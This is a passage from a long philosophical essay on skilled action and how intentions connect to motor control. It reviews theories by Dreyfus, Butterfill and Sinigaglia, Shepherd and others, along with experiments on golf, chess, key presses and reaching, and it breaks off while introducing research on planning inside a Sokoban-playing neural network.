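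Christensen adjusted to these changes more fluently than the older theories would predict. Automatic learning is too slow to have produced such large adjustments so quickly, and on those theories thought should also have been too slow to manage them. Christensen and Bicknell explain his success partly by his understanding of causes, which let him work out what some features of the new bike and technique would do and form a strategy that used them. He also kept assessing his strategy while carrying it out, and sometimes changed or abandoned it halfway. This conflicts with Michael Bratman's influential theory of intention, on which a person normally settles on a plan and then stops reconsidering it.

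The study followed only one rider, who co-wrote the paper and helped develop the theory it supports. He was also still learning, and Dreyfus agrees that learners make plans and choose between them. The rides therefore count against the idea that thought is always too slow to guide fast action, but not against Dreyfus's description of experts.

Christensen understood an important riding technique in the abstract and believed he was using it, but he was doing it wrongly until Bicknell noticed and corrected him. Christensen and Bicknell say that he had failed to map his abstract idea of the technique onto the representations that controlled his movements. If such a mapping can fail, a theory that divides skill between thought and movement should explain how it succeeds.

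### The intention-to-movement problem

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, gave this question its best-known form. They first argue that some motor representations represent outcomes, such as grasping an object, and not just muscle contractions. One closes the hand to grasp something with ordinary pliers but opens it with reverse pliers. Researchers have found activity in the motor system that accompanies grasping with either tool, despite the opposite movements. They have also found activity that differs between grasping food to eat it and grasping it to put it somewhere else, although the grasping movement is the same.

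Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that such activity represents the outcome, rather than merely accompanying it, because the motor system needs this information to plan and monitor movement. The best way to grip a heavy frying pan, for example, depends on whether one will carry it or empty it. This argument relies partly on what would be useful to a motor system, so it is less direct than the evidence from the pliers.

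They then argue that motor representations and intentions differ in format. A line on a map and a list of written directions can describe the same route in different formats. When people judge whether a picture shows a left or a right hand, they are less accurate if the hand is in a position that would be awkward to adopt. Awkwardness has no such effect when they judge rotated letters. Patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, do not show this difference between hands and letters. This suggests that healthy people judge hands using representations that are subject to the body's constraints. Intentions are less constrained; for example, someone can intend to cross seven bridges in 48 hours without having decided which bridges.

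Butterfill and Sinigaglia infer that no single planning process can use both formats. They imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is plunging her into freezing water. She decides to pull a lever instead of pressing a button, and her motor system then represents reaching for that lever. Her decision and the motor representation can hardly agree by coincidence. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the task of explaining this agreement the interface problem. It is narrower than Bermúdez's question about how two kinds of explanation are related, and "the intention-to-movement problem" is a clearer name.

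In the tennis example, the player intends a drop shot, and her motor system represents a loose grip and a path for the racket. These match, in Butterfill and Sinigaglia's sense, because carrying out the movement would normally be at least part of playing a drop shot. The sight of a short ball would not be enough to cause both the intention and the motor representation, because the same ball could have led her to drive it deep if she had been following a different plan. Something in her might instead translate the intention into the format of movement, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia put this possibility aside because, they say, nobody knows anything about such a translation or how to investigate it.

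An intention to perform a skilled action may contain little detail about how the action is carried out. Logan and Crump (2010) asked people who typed 68 words a minute on average to type only those letters of a word that they would normally type with one hand. The typists became much slower and less accurate. They could intend a word and type it fluently, but they did not know which hand typed which letters, so they could not easily form an intention to type only one hand's letters.

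### Referring to a movement without describing it

As a solution, Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that an intention can defer to a motor representation, much as an instruction can defer to a map. Someone who says "Follow this route!" while pointing at a line on a map identifies a route without having to describe it, because the instruction defers to the map. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works, and think, "Do that!" Her thought is about a kind of action, and the motor representation she used in imagining it determines which kind.

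The tennis player could form her intention in this way too. She has felt herself take the pace off the ball in practice, so she can now think of the stroke as *that* shot. Butterfill and Sinigaglia say that she needs experience of the action only to acquire the concept, so she need not imagine the stroke again in the middle of a rally. When she intends to do *that*, her intention includes no separate description of the stroke that her motor processes could fail to match.

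Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, object that this assumes what it should explain. A person who says "this route" has to know which line to point at. Likewise, the player has motor representations for lobs, slices and volleys as well as drop shots, and something must direct her intention to the right one. The objection is weaker when she has just imagined the shot, because the relevant representation is already active, than when she decides on a drop shot during a rally without imagining it first. A complete answer must also explain how her intention and the motor representation stay matched during the shot. For example, if the ball skids after she has begun her swing, she has to change the movement but still play a drop shot.

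### Schemas that practice connects to concepts

Mylopoulos and Pacherie place motor schemas between the intention and the detailed movement. A motor schema is a stable, general representation of a type of action that leaves some values open. A schema for reaching, for instance, might leave open the distance to the target, the speed of approach and the angles of the arm and elbow. They also distinguish two ways of having a concept of an action. A figure-skating fan may know exactly what a triple salchow is without being able to do one. A skater who has learned the jump by performing it has an executable concept, which can activate the matching schema.

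On this account, years of practice have connected the player's concept of a drop shot to a schema for it. Her intention activates the schema, and what she sees of the ball helps fill in the missing values, such as the height of the racket. Her intention makes some movements more likely but does not fix every detail. Attention may help by picking out the information that matters for the shot. A beginner who has only watched drop shots on television has a concept of the shot, as a fan does, but no schema for his intention to activate.

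There is some evidence that what people know about an object can affect even the fine detail of a movement. McIntosh and Lashley (2008) used matchboxes from two familiar British brands, one 25 per cent larger than the other, and made a replica of the larger box at the size of the smaller one. People opened their hands wider for this replica than for a real box of the smaller brand, although the two were the same size, so the brand they recognised had influenced their grip.

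Shepherd objects that the schema doesn't solve the problem. If the concept is in the format of thought and the schema is in the format of movement, they differ just as much as the intention and the motor representation did. Mylopoulos and Pacherie can answer that practice has linked this particular concept and schema, just as a name becomes linked to a face without resembling it. This answer works for a familiar shot such as a "drop shot". It works less well when the player thinks "the same again, but a foot shorter and more to the left", since she may never have practised that combination. A link between one concept and one schema does not explain how a new thought produces a suitable new movement.

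### Intentions with two formats

Shepherd himself proposes that intentions lead a "double life". An intention can have some content in the format of thought, which lets the person reason with it, and some in the format of movement, which the motor system can use directly. When the player decides on a drop shot, she intends to land the ball short because her opponent is slow, and she also intends a soft, brushing movement whose feel she knows. The two contents match because she combined them in a single intention.

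He bases this on experiments in which people move a stylus towards a target on a screen. They cannot see their hands, and the cursor moves at an angle to the hand's direction, for example 45 degrees. Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006) told participants about the rotation and gave them landmarks to aim at. The participants corrected for it immediately, but over further trials their hands drifted off target because the motor system kept adjusting to the mismatch between the expected and seen movement. Taylor and Ivry (2011) ran 320 trials instead of 80, and by the end participants had almost eliminated the error, some by deliberately changing their aim.

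Day and colleagues (2016) found that the automatic adjustment was greatest around the direction each person most often aimed, not the direction the hand went. Shepherd concludes that the intention must give the direction of aim in a form the motor system can use. The experiment shows that conscious aims influence automatic learning, but the effect would be the same whether the intention itself had two formats or was translated into an instruction for the motor system.

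Another difficulty is explaining how the two kinds of content combine within the intention. Shepherd answers that every theory of thought faces this problem, since people combine different formats in many areas, such as when they reason with maps or rough quantities. He suggests that learning solves it. A person attempting an unfamiliar action may have to think about how the movement should feel, and as the movement becomes familiar, she connects it to concepts she can reason with. Eventually a brief thought such as "grasp my mug" may trigger the whole movement. In *Motor Intentions* (2017), Chiara Brozzo likewise argues that some genuine intentions are as detailed as some motor representations.

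Mylopoulos and Pacherie doubt that people have this kind of access to their motor representations. In one experiment they cite, a target jumped while participants were reaching for it. The participants corrected their reach smoothly but did not notice the jump until almost half a second later. When people imagine moving, they may be aware only of how the movement would feel. Shepherd can accept that people lack this access to fast corrections, because he needs only some motor content to be available before the stroke begins.

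Fridland's work suggests another way in which practice could bring intentions and movements closer. A gymnast may spend an afternoon practising only where she puts her hands on the beam, so that hand placement, usually a means, is temporarily her goal. A tennis player can similarly practise softening her grip. If this makes grip a part of her drop shot that can be varied separately, she can later intend to play the shot with an even softer grip, which she could not have done when the stroke was a single clumsy movement. Practice would then have changed both what she can intend and what her motor system can vary. It remains unclear how the intention to soften her grip leads to a change in the right part of the stroke.

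Christensen (2020), in *The skill of translating thought into action*, thinks that everyone in the debate accepted Butterfill and Sinigaglia's rejection of translation too readily. Researchers on motor control have usually assumed that translation occurs. Unlike a good translation of a sentence, it need not reproduce the same content in another format. The thought "drop shot, but shorter" only has to produce a movement that is suitably related to it. Christensen argues that the brain builds such connections during development and practice, using general rules for linking one system of representations to another. This is the most promising reply to the problem of new combinations, and it fits his own trouble on the mountain bike, where the connection was still faulty. But it does not yet explain how the brain translates thoughts into movements.

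Even a reliable match may not be enough for skilled action. Mylopoulos and Pacherie describe a man who means to kneel and propose marriage, but is so overcome with emotion that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement he intended, yet he did not kneel intentionally. *The Problem of Causal Deviance* (2025) reviews four answers to the intention-to-movement problem as attempts to solve this problem too. Mylopoulos and Pacherie say that many such cases lack a motor representation guiding the movement. But suppose the thought of playing a drop shot makes our player nervous, and her nerves happen to trigger the right motor representation. The shot now has a motor representation guiding it, but still seems to be an accident. A good answer therefore has to specify how the intention brings about the motor representation, and a bare association between them may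 not be specific enough.

### Levy on what know-how requires

Levy counts motor representations as part of knowing how to play a stroke, which is natural if they contribute so much to its skill. He calls a process intelligent if it can adapt flexibly and appropriately to disturbances, and he thinks motor processes can do this. He describes motor representations, in a phrase Shepherd quotes, as "representations in virtue of which agents possess knowledge".

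On this view, the beginner at the swimming pool still sinks because he lacks suitable motor representations. But Levy's test for intelligence seems too easy to pass. The circuits that narrow a player's pupils also adapt appropriately to changing light, but they give her no knowledge. Shepherd adds that the automatic adjustments in the stylus experiments continued even when they spoiled successful aiming, so motor processes can be flexible without being sensitive to success. Levy could answer that a process contributes to know-how only when it serves something the person is trying to do. His answer would then depend on a solution to the intention-to-movement problem, and he accepts Butterfill and Sinigaglia's.

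### The objection that the layers create the problem

The intention-to-movement problem arises only if intentions and motor processes both have content, in different formats. Many enactivists, who explain skill by the body's continuous interaction with its surroundings, deny that contentful representations guide skilled movement. So do many ecological psychologists, who explain skill by the opportunities for action that people perceive. Both groups can object that philosophers create the problem themselves when they split skill into a thinking layer and a moving layer.

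Cappuccio (2023) argues against such mixed accounts in *Dreyfus is right*. He calls views on which both habits and contentful knowledge contribute to skill "Conciliatory Habitualism", and says that they keep the mistaken premises of intellectualism. He holds that only habits make an action skilful, and that an action is less skilful the more it relies on knowledge of facts. On this view, practice has disposed the tennis player to play a drop shot when the ball is short and her opponent is far away, and she has no inner instruction that needs translating.

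If a player hears that her opponent is injured, she can change her next shot at once, although her habits are almost the same as before. Denying that there are motor representations removes the problem about formats, but one still has to explain how understanding a sentence could affect her movement. Cappuccio holds that strategic decisions can help skilful execution only in the form of habits without content. This is plausible for a tactic she has drilled, but less so for one she has only just thought of.

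Çavuş and Yoshimi, in *A Pluralist Approach to Merleau-Pontian Cognitive Science*, offer a reply that keeps much of what Dreyfus found in Merleau-Ponty. They agree that people can act skilfully without explicit thoughts, but hold that skilled action still uses simpler representations, which combine sensory information and guide behaviour. Explicit thought constantly mixes with such action, as when two friends cook together and one asks the other to add salt. They show how simple a guiding representation can be by describing two simulated vehicles, each with two sensors and one motor, that circle each other. The state of each vehicle's sensors tracks the other vehicle's position and steers its own vehicle accordingly. Dreyfus would probably call this representation only in the weak sense he had already allowed. The cooking example supports their view better, because the friends' talk changes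 what they do without interrupting their skilled activity.

Cappuccio answers cases like this with an argument from Dreyfus. At a conference in Oslo in 2006, critics told Dreyfus that professional skiers study the snow and deliberately adjust their posture during a race. He replied that skiers stop performing as experts while they do this. Cappuccio defends the reply by arguing that a good result is not sufficient evidence of expertise. Even if an experiment showed that skiers who think about the snow finish sooner, he could still deny that they ski more skilfully. Experiments can, however, test his further claim that such knowledge rarely improves results.

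## Experiments on whether thought and goals guide expert performance

Researchers can test Cappuccio's claim that thinking rarely helps an expert. Psychologists have told skilled people what to attend to while they perform and compared the results. Other experiments test whether a long-practised movement still depends on the person's current goal.

### Golf putts and football dribbles

In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues recruited 21 student golfers who had played for a high-school team for at least two years or had a handicap below eight. They putted from between 1.2 and 1.5 metres and tried to stop the ball on a small square of tape. During one set of 20 putts, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. During another set, they monitored their swing and said "stop" the moment the club head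 finished its follow-through.

The golfers' putts stopped an average of 13.7 cm from the centre of the target when they were listening to tones, and 19.4 cm when they were monitoring their swing. In 20 practice putts with no second task, the average was 15.1 cm. Monitoring the swing therefore made the golfers less accurate, while listening to tones had no measurable harmful effect.

The second experiment compared ten footballers, who had played competitively for 13 years on average, with ten novices. All were right-footed. They dribbled a ball through six cones as fast as they could, using only one foot at a time. In one condition they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever it came up. In the other they attended to the foot they were dribbling with, so that when a tone sounded they could say whether the inside or outside of that foot had just touched the ball.

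| Average time in seconds | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novices, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players only when they used their right foot. With the left, they were faster when they attended to it, as the novices were with either foot. To explain this, Beilock and colleagues propose that beginners hold the steps of a movement in mind and work through them, and that practice joins the steps into a procedure that runs without attention. Attending to one step breaks the procedure up again, which slows it down and allows errors where the steps join. On this account, the footballers had not practised enough with their left feet to form much of a procedure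 that attention could disrupt.

These results support Dreyfus less than they seem to, because the tasks made players attend to details they don't normally need. A golfer doesn't need to know exactly when the club stops, since the ball has gone by the end of the follow-through. A footballer has little use for keeping track of which side of her foot touched the ball. The results show that attending to a useless detail harms a practised movement. Thinking about the slope of a green, or about which defender is out of position, might have quite different effects.

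Listening to tones did not stop the golfers from thinking about their putts either. A putt took about ten seconds from the first look to the stroke, and the tone they had to report came only once or twice during it. Golfers who putted less accurately also missed more of these tones, which Beilock and colleagues take as a sign that some golfers were still attending to the putt. All the golfers were trying to reach the square throughout, so the experiment did not test whether they could putt without that goal.

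### Montero's objections and the later evidence

Montero objects that studies like these make people attend to things they have not trained themselves to attend to. In an interview with Marshall, *thought in action panpsychism and not using the f word*, she limits her claim to professionals, such as leading athletes, dancers and chess grandmasters, and accepts much of what Dreyfus says about opening doors and driving to work. She thinks a professional usually has some aspect of her performance consciously in mind, perhaps her speed or the rotation of her hips, and does the rest without attending to it. *Thought in Action*, a review of her 2016 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports her view that dancers' thoughts about their movements, and their felt awareness of them, are often a crucial part of dancing well. She also suggests that thinking may be a result of poor performance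 rather than its cause, because an expert who is already performing badly has a reason to stop and think.

College golfers are not professionals, so Montero can accept Beilock's figures. But restricting her claim to professionals carries the same risk as Dreyfus's reply about the skiers. If any expert whom attention harms can be dismissed as not expert enough, no result could count against her. Her claim requires professionals to perform as well when they attend to their chosen aspect of a movement as when something distracts them from it, which an experiment could feasibly test.

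The basic finding has held up in similar tasks. In *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, Beilock and Gray (2012) had golfers judge whether a sound came nearer the start or the end of part of their swing. Expert golfers again putted least accurately when they had to make this judgment. *In praise of conscious awareness*, which defends a role for attention in expert sport, lists comparable results from baseball batting and football dribbling.

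Choking under pressure seems to offer evidence from outside the laboratory, since some experts may miss easy shots in finals because pressure makes them monitor their movements and the monitoring disrupts them. Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues (2022), in *Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship*, reviewed 29 studies with 904 participants to check both steps. Pressure increased people's conscious processing of their movements in 64 per cent of 56 comparisons. Only 12 comparisons examined whether this increase was associated with a change in performance. Five found that it was, but none of these five involved expert athletes, who featured in very few of the 12. Two studies tested directly whether conscious processing accounted for the effect of pressure on performance, and neither found that it did.

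The second step therefore lacks support. Pressure can also harm performance by distracting people with worries, and DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) argue that distraction and self-monitoring each cause failure in different circumstances. For example, a player who misses an easy volley on match point may have been worrying about losing or paying attention to her wrist.

A much larger body of research compares attending to one's own body (an internal focus) with attending to the effect one wants to produce (an external focus). Seven meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found an advantage for an external focus. In *Reporting bias, not external focus*, McKay, Corson and colleagues reanalysed the data from the most comprehensive of them and allowed for the possibility that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. This correction reduced the estimated benefit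 for immediate performance from 0.26 standard deviations to 0.01.

McKay and colleagues' result does not overturn Beilock's, because they compared one focus of attention with another, while she compared attention to the movement with distraction from it. Her golfers also monitored the club, which many researchers would call an external focus. But the correction is a reason for caution about small studies in this field, and it undermines the general advice that athletes should never think about their bodies. McKay and colleagues also found that the effects varied greatly between studies, for reasons nobody has identified.

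More recent work has not settled the matter. In *The farther, the better?*, Zang, Guo and Wang (2025) conclude from another meta-analysis that experienced performers do better when they focus on an effect further from the body, such as where the ball will land rather than the racket. McKay and colleagues had found an average benefit of about zero for a more distant focus after correcting for bias, though they did not separate experienced performers from novices. A 2026 position statement from Exercise and Sports Science Australia, *Performance Under Pressure in Sport*, describes athletes who succeed under pressure as feeling in control and deliberately attending to the task. In *Psychological skills and strategies enhance athlete performance under pressure*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports a review that links success under pressure to pre-performance routines, mental imagery and self-talk.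 These findings suggest that thinking is compatible with expert performance, but a tennis player can do most of this thinking before she serves.

Beilock's results count against the view that an expert can attend to every part of a movement without performing worse. Few of Dreyfus's opponents hold this view. McDowell held that Knoblauch threw badly because he attended to the parts of the throw, so McDowell can expect Beilock's golfers to putt badly for the same reason. Stanley and Krakauer hold that a player can use knowledge without attending to it. In Mesh, automatic processes handle most of the execution. Dreyfus also predicted the results, but they do not support his further claim that thought of any kind lowers an expert's performance to the level of competence.

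Beilock's putting experiments also don't support Dreyfus's denial of representations. Gottlieb (2014), in *Know-How, procedural knowledge, and choking under pressure*, points out that on Beilock's account practice changes how the brain stores the knowledge behind a skill, so that the knowledge guides movement without attention. Dreyfus thinks the beginner's rules drop out altogether, like training wheels taken off a bicycle. Hutto and Sánchez-García (2014), in *Choking RECtified*, quote Beilock's comparison of procedural memory to a toolbox containing a "recipe" for a golf putt. They prefer an account without recipes, on which experience changes the opportunities for action that a player perceives. Both accounts predict that monitoring will harm performance, so the putting scores don't favour either one.

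### What a string quartet reports

The philosopher Simon Høffding followed the Danish String Quartet for years, asking these expert musicians what goes through their minds. *Playing together without communicating?*, by Schiavio and Høffding, draws on 12 hours of interviews recorded on tours of Denmark and England in 2012 and 2013. According to Foultier's (2020) *Review of Simon Høffding, A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption*, Høffding expected the musicians' most intense experiences to confirm Dreyfus's account, but changed his mind as the work went on.

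Høffding distinguishes five states. In the first and most common, the playing goes smoothly and leaves the musician free to reflect, imagine, or notice what is happening in the room. In the second, the musician's mind wanders, perhaps to the supermarket, while he plays on as if by autopilot. In the third, a pain, an accident or an inattentive audience disrupts the playing. In the fourth, which occurs to some degree in almost every concert, the musician has the sense of watching the performance from above. The fifth and rarest state involves a loss of normal perception and of memory, and the cellist calls it a kind of "blackout". Only this state resembles the mindless coping that Dreyfus describes. Høffding concludes in *What is Skilled Coping?* that coping covers a range of connected states, from highly reflective ones to something like a trance.

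The interviews count against the claim that experts at their best never reflect. Dreyfus could reply that the quartet plays best during the blackouts. The interviews don't rule this out, because nobody rated the performances. He could also say that a violinist who thinks about the next phrase still moves his fingers without thought. He would then give up the idea that thought harms expertise but keep the idea that it does not guide each movement, which many of his critics also accept. Foultier also says that Høffding misreads one of the passages he uses to accuse Dreyfus of a dualism between coping and reflection.

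A cellist who reports a blackout may have had thoughts he cannot remember. *The Influence of Sport Expertise on Response and Cognitive Inhibition*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier findings that expert athletes give poorer accounts of particular performances than their knowledge of the skill would suggest. Psychologists call this expertise-induced amnesia. Even if the cellist had no conscious thoughts, unconscious states might still have represented the next note or the sound he wanted. Kim (2021) gives an example in *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*, an interview with Krakauer, who can enter his six-digit bank code at a cash machine but cannot say what it is. Something he cannot report fixes the order of the digits.

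The same caution applies to reports of thought. A violinist may honestly say that he was thinking about a phrase even if he would have played it the same way without the thought.

### Chess at speed

In chess, a computer can judge the quality of each move, and researchers can vary how long the players think. The Dreyfus brothers describe their own test in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Julio Kaplan, an international master, added up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. The brothers concluded that a master can play fluent, coordinated chess while his analytical mind is fully occupied.

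Kaplan's test involved one player facing a weaker opponent, and the brothers did not report how much better he would have played without the sums. Robbins and colleagues made that comparison in *Working Memory in Chess* (1996). They asked players from club level to grandmaster to choose moves while doing a second task. Repeating a word did not make their choices worse, but tapping keys in a pattern, which occupies spatial memory, did, and so did producing random letters, which demands constant attention. The effect was about as large for stronger players as for weaker ones. If masters simply responded to the look of a position, these tasks should have affected them less than they affected weaker players.

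Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied Garry Kasparov's play, when he was world champion, against four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him a fraction of his usual time for each move. His results corresponded to a rating of about 2650, compared with 2750 in ordinary tournaments. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, so Kasparov played worse than usual but still at grandmaster level. Gobet and Simon inferred that recognising familiar patterns matters more to a grandmaster than calculating ahead.

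Bruce Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than a twentieth of the usual time. Results in these games accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. The best players in slow games are therefore mostly also the best in fast ones. This would be true even if everyone played much worse at speed, so the figure does not measure how good fast chess is compared with slow chess.

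Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the effect of having less time to think more directly, by using a computer to look for serious errors in grandmasters' games. The grandmasters made about five per thousand moves in slow games and about seven in rapid games, which allowed each player less than half an hour. Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked experts and weaker tournament players to think aloud about chess problems, then compared the first move each player mentioned with their final choice. Both groups chose better moves after deliberating, on both hard and easy problems.

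Fast play can also involve thought. Montero told Marshall about an experiment in which four strong players, one of them a retired international master, played games with one minute a side and said aloud whatever came to mind. They talked almost without stopping about their reasons for moves and felt that they played as well as usual, though they had expected talking to slow them down too much. Montero admits that her experiment was too coarse to detect a small decline in their play. Some of the talk may also have been commentary on moves they had already chosen.

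Dreyfus was therefore nearly right that excellent players play only slightly worse at speed, and his account of trained perception explains this well. But players do benefit from longer thought, which counts against his claim that deliberation takes an expert down to a lower level. He and his brother held a more moderate view in 1986, when they allowed that an expert with enough time will reflect on whether her intuition fits the situation. Both that view and intellectualism are compatible with the chess results, but intellectualists still have to explain how a master finds a good move in a second or two. None of these studies tests whether goals guide performance, since every player was trying to win.

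### Removing the reason for a trained response

Suppose the tennis player has hit thousands of passing shots down the line, and then agrees to lose the next point. Her practised stroke depends on her present goal if she hits the ball out when she is rushed, but not if she still hits a passing shot.

Psychologists developed this kind of test for animals and call it devaluation. In an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others earned 500. He then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, so that they no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, he let the rats press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. This was essential because a rat that received more of the pellets it now disliked could learn from them to stop pressing. Among the rats that had been made ill, those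 that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats that had not become ill, while those that had earned 500 pressed as much as before.

Suppose half of all presses bring a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. An animal that works out the value of pressing from its likely result gets 0.5 × 10 = 5. If pellets become worth nothing to it, the same calculation gives 0.5 × 0 = 0, and the animal stops at once. An animal that has only stored 5 as the value of pressing will continue until further unrewarding presses lower that number. Model-free learning, which Dreyfus cites to show how skill could develop without a represented goal, stores values in this second way. The rats with little training knew what pressing was for, while those with more training kept pressing even when the pellets were worth nothing to them.

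In rats, practice gradually disconnects skilled movements from the goals they once served, but this effect has been hard to produce in people. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five attempts to make people less sensitive to devaluation by training them for longer, all of which failed.

In *Time-Dependent Competition Between Goal-Directed and Habitual Response Preparation*, Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) suspected that the habits existed but that people had time to overrule them. Over four days, their participants practised pressing one of four keys for each of four symbols. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols, and the participants learned the new arrangement easily. In the test that followed, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the last one. The experimenters controlled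 how long participants had to prepare by varying how long before that tone the symbol appeared.

People guessed when they had very little time and pressed the new key when they had plenty. When they had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key, which they knew to be wrong. Hardwick and colleagues infer that seeing a symbol automatically prepares the practised response, and that a slower process then replaces it with the one the person now wants. Further practice made the old response ready sooner, so people were more likely to press the old key by mistake.

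This experiment differs from Adams's test in that the participants wanted to press the right key throughout, and only which key was right changed. It shows that people can apply a new rule too late to stop an old response, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone lost interest in being right. Pressing keys for symbols is also a much simpler skill than returning a serve.

Even so, the result is awkward for the view that a person's current aims shape every part of a practised action. Fridland's view of motor control needs an exception for responses that the situation prepares regardless of what the person now intends. The automatic preparation fits Dreyfus's view, since the symbol appears to draw out the trained response. But when participants had a fraction of a second longer, they reliably followed a rule they had only just learned, despite four days of practising the trained response.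 This is harder for Dreyfus to explain, because he would have to say that they stopped coping and started following a rule within a single key press. Accounts that combine intentions with motor processes can explain both findings, but perhaps too easily, since they could also have explained the opposite result by supposing that the intention acts faster.

### Adaptation that defeats the person's own strategy

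In Mazzoni and Krakauer's stylus experiment, a motor process worked against an instruction for much longer than half a second. The experimenters told participants to cancel the cursor's 45-degree rotation by aiming at a neighbouring target. This worked perfectly at first, but then their hands drifted too far. A motor system that corrected only for missing the target would not have adapted, because the strategy had already removed that error. Participants adapted about as fast as people who had no strategy, because the cursor was still landing 45 degrees from where they aimed.

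Morehead and colleagues (2017) produced an even starker conflict by using a cursor that always travelled at a fixed angle from the target, whichever way the hand moved. They told participants this and asked them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. The participants' hands still drifted away from the cursor, mostly without their noticing.

The person's goal has some bearing on this process. In *The Influence of Task Outcome on Implicit Motor Learning*, Kim and colleagues (2019) also fixed the cursor's angle, but in one condition they made the target large enough for the cursor to land inside it. People's hands drifted less in that condition, although the angle and the instruction to ignore the cursor were the same. Some signal that the cursor had hit the target reached the adaptation process and weakened it.

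Krakauer describes a related failure in his interview with Kim. People with cerebellar ataxia, a disorder of coordination, may keep using a damaged way of learning a task even when they have an intact one. His group got them to use the intact one by presenting the task differently. When the researchers stopped presenting it that way, the patients went back to the damaged way of learning, even though they had realised that the intact one worked.

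These results support Shepherd's objection to Levy that a motor process can adapt flexibly without serving what the person is trying to do. If the process has a goal, perhaps to make movements go where she aims them, that goal belongs to a part of her, like the goal we might ascribe to the circuits that control her pupils. Stanley and Krakauer can accept this, because they never claimed that knowledge controls how precisely someone moves. Dreyfus can accept it too, but it gives him little help. The process corrects a mismatch between the expected and actual results of a movement, and it is difficult to describe that mismatch without saying that something in the brain represents what the person expected.

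### Fast corrections that follow the task

Goals can influence even very fast corrections, so trained circuits alone do not govern all fast actions. In 1956 P. H. Hammond told people either to resist or to let go when their arm was pulled, then pulled it suddenly. The arm muscle's response differed between the two instructions about 50 milliseconds after the pull, sooner than anyone can decide to react.

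Pruszynski and colleagues (2008) found a more finely graded effect. A robot arm knocked each participant's hand in a given direction, and the participant had to move it into a target. The knock pushed the hand towards the target in some trials and away from it in others. The first burst of muscle activity, within 45 milliseconds of the knock, was the same wherever the target was. The next burst, which ended by about 105 milliseconds, was larger when the hand had further to go to reach the target.

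Nashed and colleagues (2012) had people reach for either a small circle or a wide bar while a robot sometimes pushed their hand sideways. Those reaching for the circle steered back to it, while those reaching for the bar let the hand carry on to a new point along it, since any point would do. Although the push was the same for both targets, muscle activity began to differ between them about 70 milliseconds after it. As Liu and Todorov had found with moving targets, people corrected an error to the extent that it mattered to the task.

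Some fast corrections happen even when people have been told not to make them. Pisella and colleagues (2000) told participants to stop their hand if the target jumped, but the participants often steered towards the new position first. A patient with damage to both sides of the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps to guide reaching, did not make these unwanted corrections.

The speed of a movement is therefore a poor guide to whether it reflects the person's goal, since the muscle responses at 70 milliseconds did and key presses after 400 milliseconds often did not. One likely reason is that a person who intends to resist a pull, or to reach anywhere along a bar, can prepare her motor system in advance. In the key-pressing task, she cannot choose a key until she has identified the symbol, and by then four days of practice have already prepared the wrong one. If this is right, the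 tennis player's decision to go down the line could shape a mid-swing correction that is much too fast for her to think about, provided she made the decision in time.

The corrections count against a sharp division between intelligently choosing an action and mindlessly executing it. They support Fridland's view, which the key-pressing experiment had weakened, and Stanley and Krakauer need to allow that a person's aim influences the execution of a movement more than their idea of motor acuity suggests. Intellectualists can say that the participants' knowledge of the task explains the difference, but that knowledge must have changed the settings of their motor system beforehand, because 70 milliseconds is too short a time to consult a fact.

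Dreyfus could correctly say that a bar and a circle are different situations and draw different movements from the person. But the push and the position of the arm were the same in both cases, so something in the nervous system must have differed according to the shape of the target. It may have been a state that represents the target, which the motor system compares with the position of the hand. Or it may have been only a change in how strongly the arm resists being pushed sideways, with no separate record of the target. Muscle recordings cannot distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would have to find the proposed state in the brain, alter it, and see whether the hand went to a different place.

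## What experiments find inside networks trained to plan and play

Researchers can fairly easily find one state in an artificial network, alter it and see whether the network's behaviour changes, because a computer stores every connection strength and can record or overwrite all of the network's activity. It is very hard to do the same with a tennis player's motor system and see whether the ball goes somewhere else. In the case researchers have studied most closely, they found plans. This counts against the view that people talk about goals and plans only because they don't know the mechanism, since researchers with this much access should then be able to explain the behaviour without mentioning plans.

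### A puzzle and a network without a planner

In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns a model that predicts how each action will change its situation and what reward will follow. It can then try out sequences of actions in the model before it acts. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025), a study of a network that controls robots, contrasts this with training that adjusts the system's responses directly by trial and error, which is one form of model-free learning. Dreyfus had cited model-free learning in support of his view. The term "model-free" describes what the designers supply and how they train the network, but doesn't specify what the network contains afterwards.

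The main test case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes on to four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network, meaning that its activity carries over from one moment to the next. They trained it on Sokoban by model-free learning. The usual version of DRC has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square.

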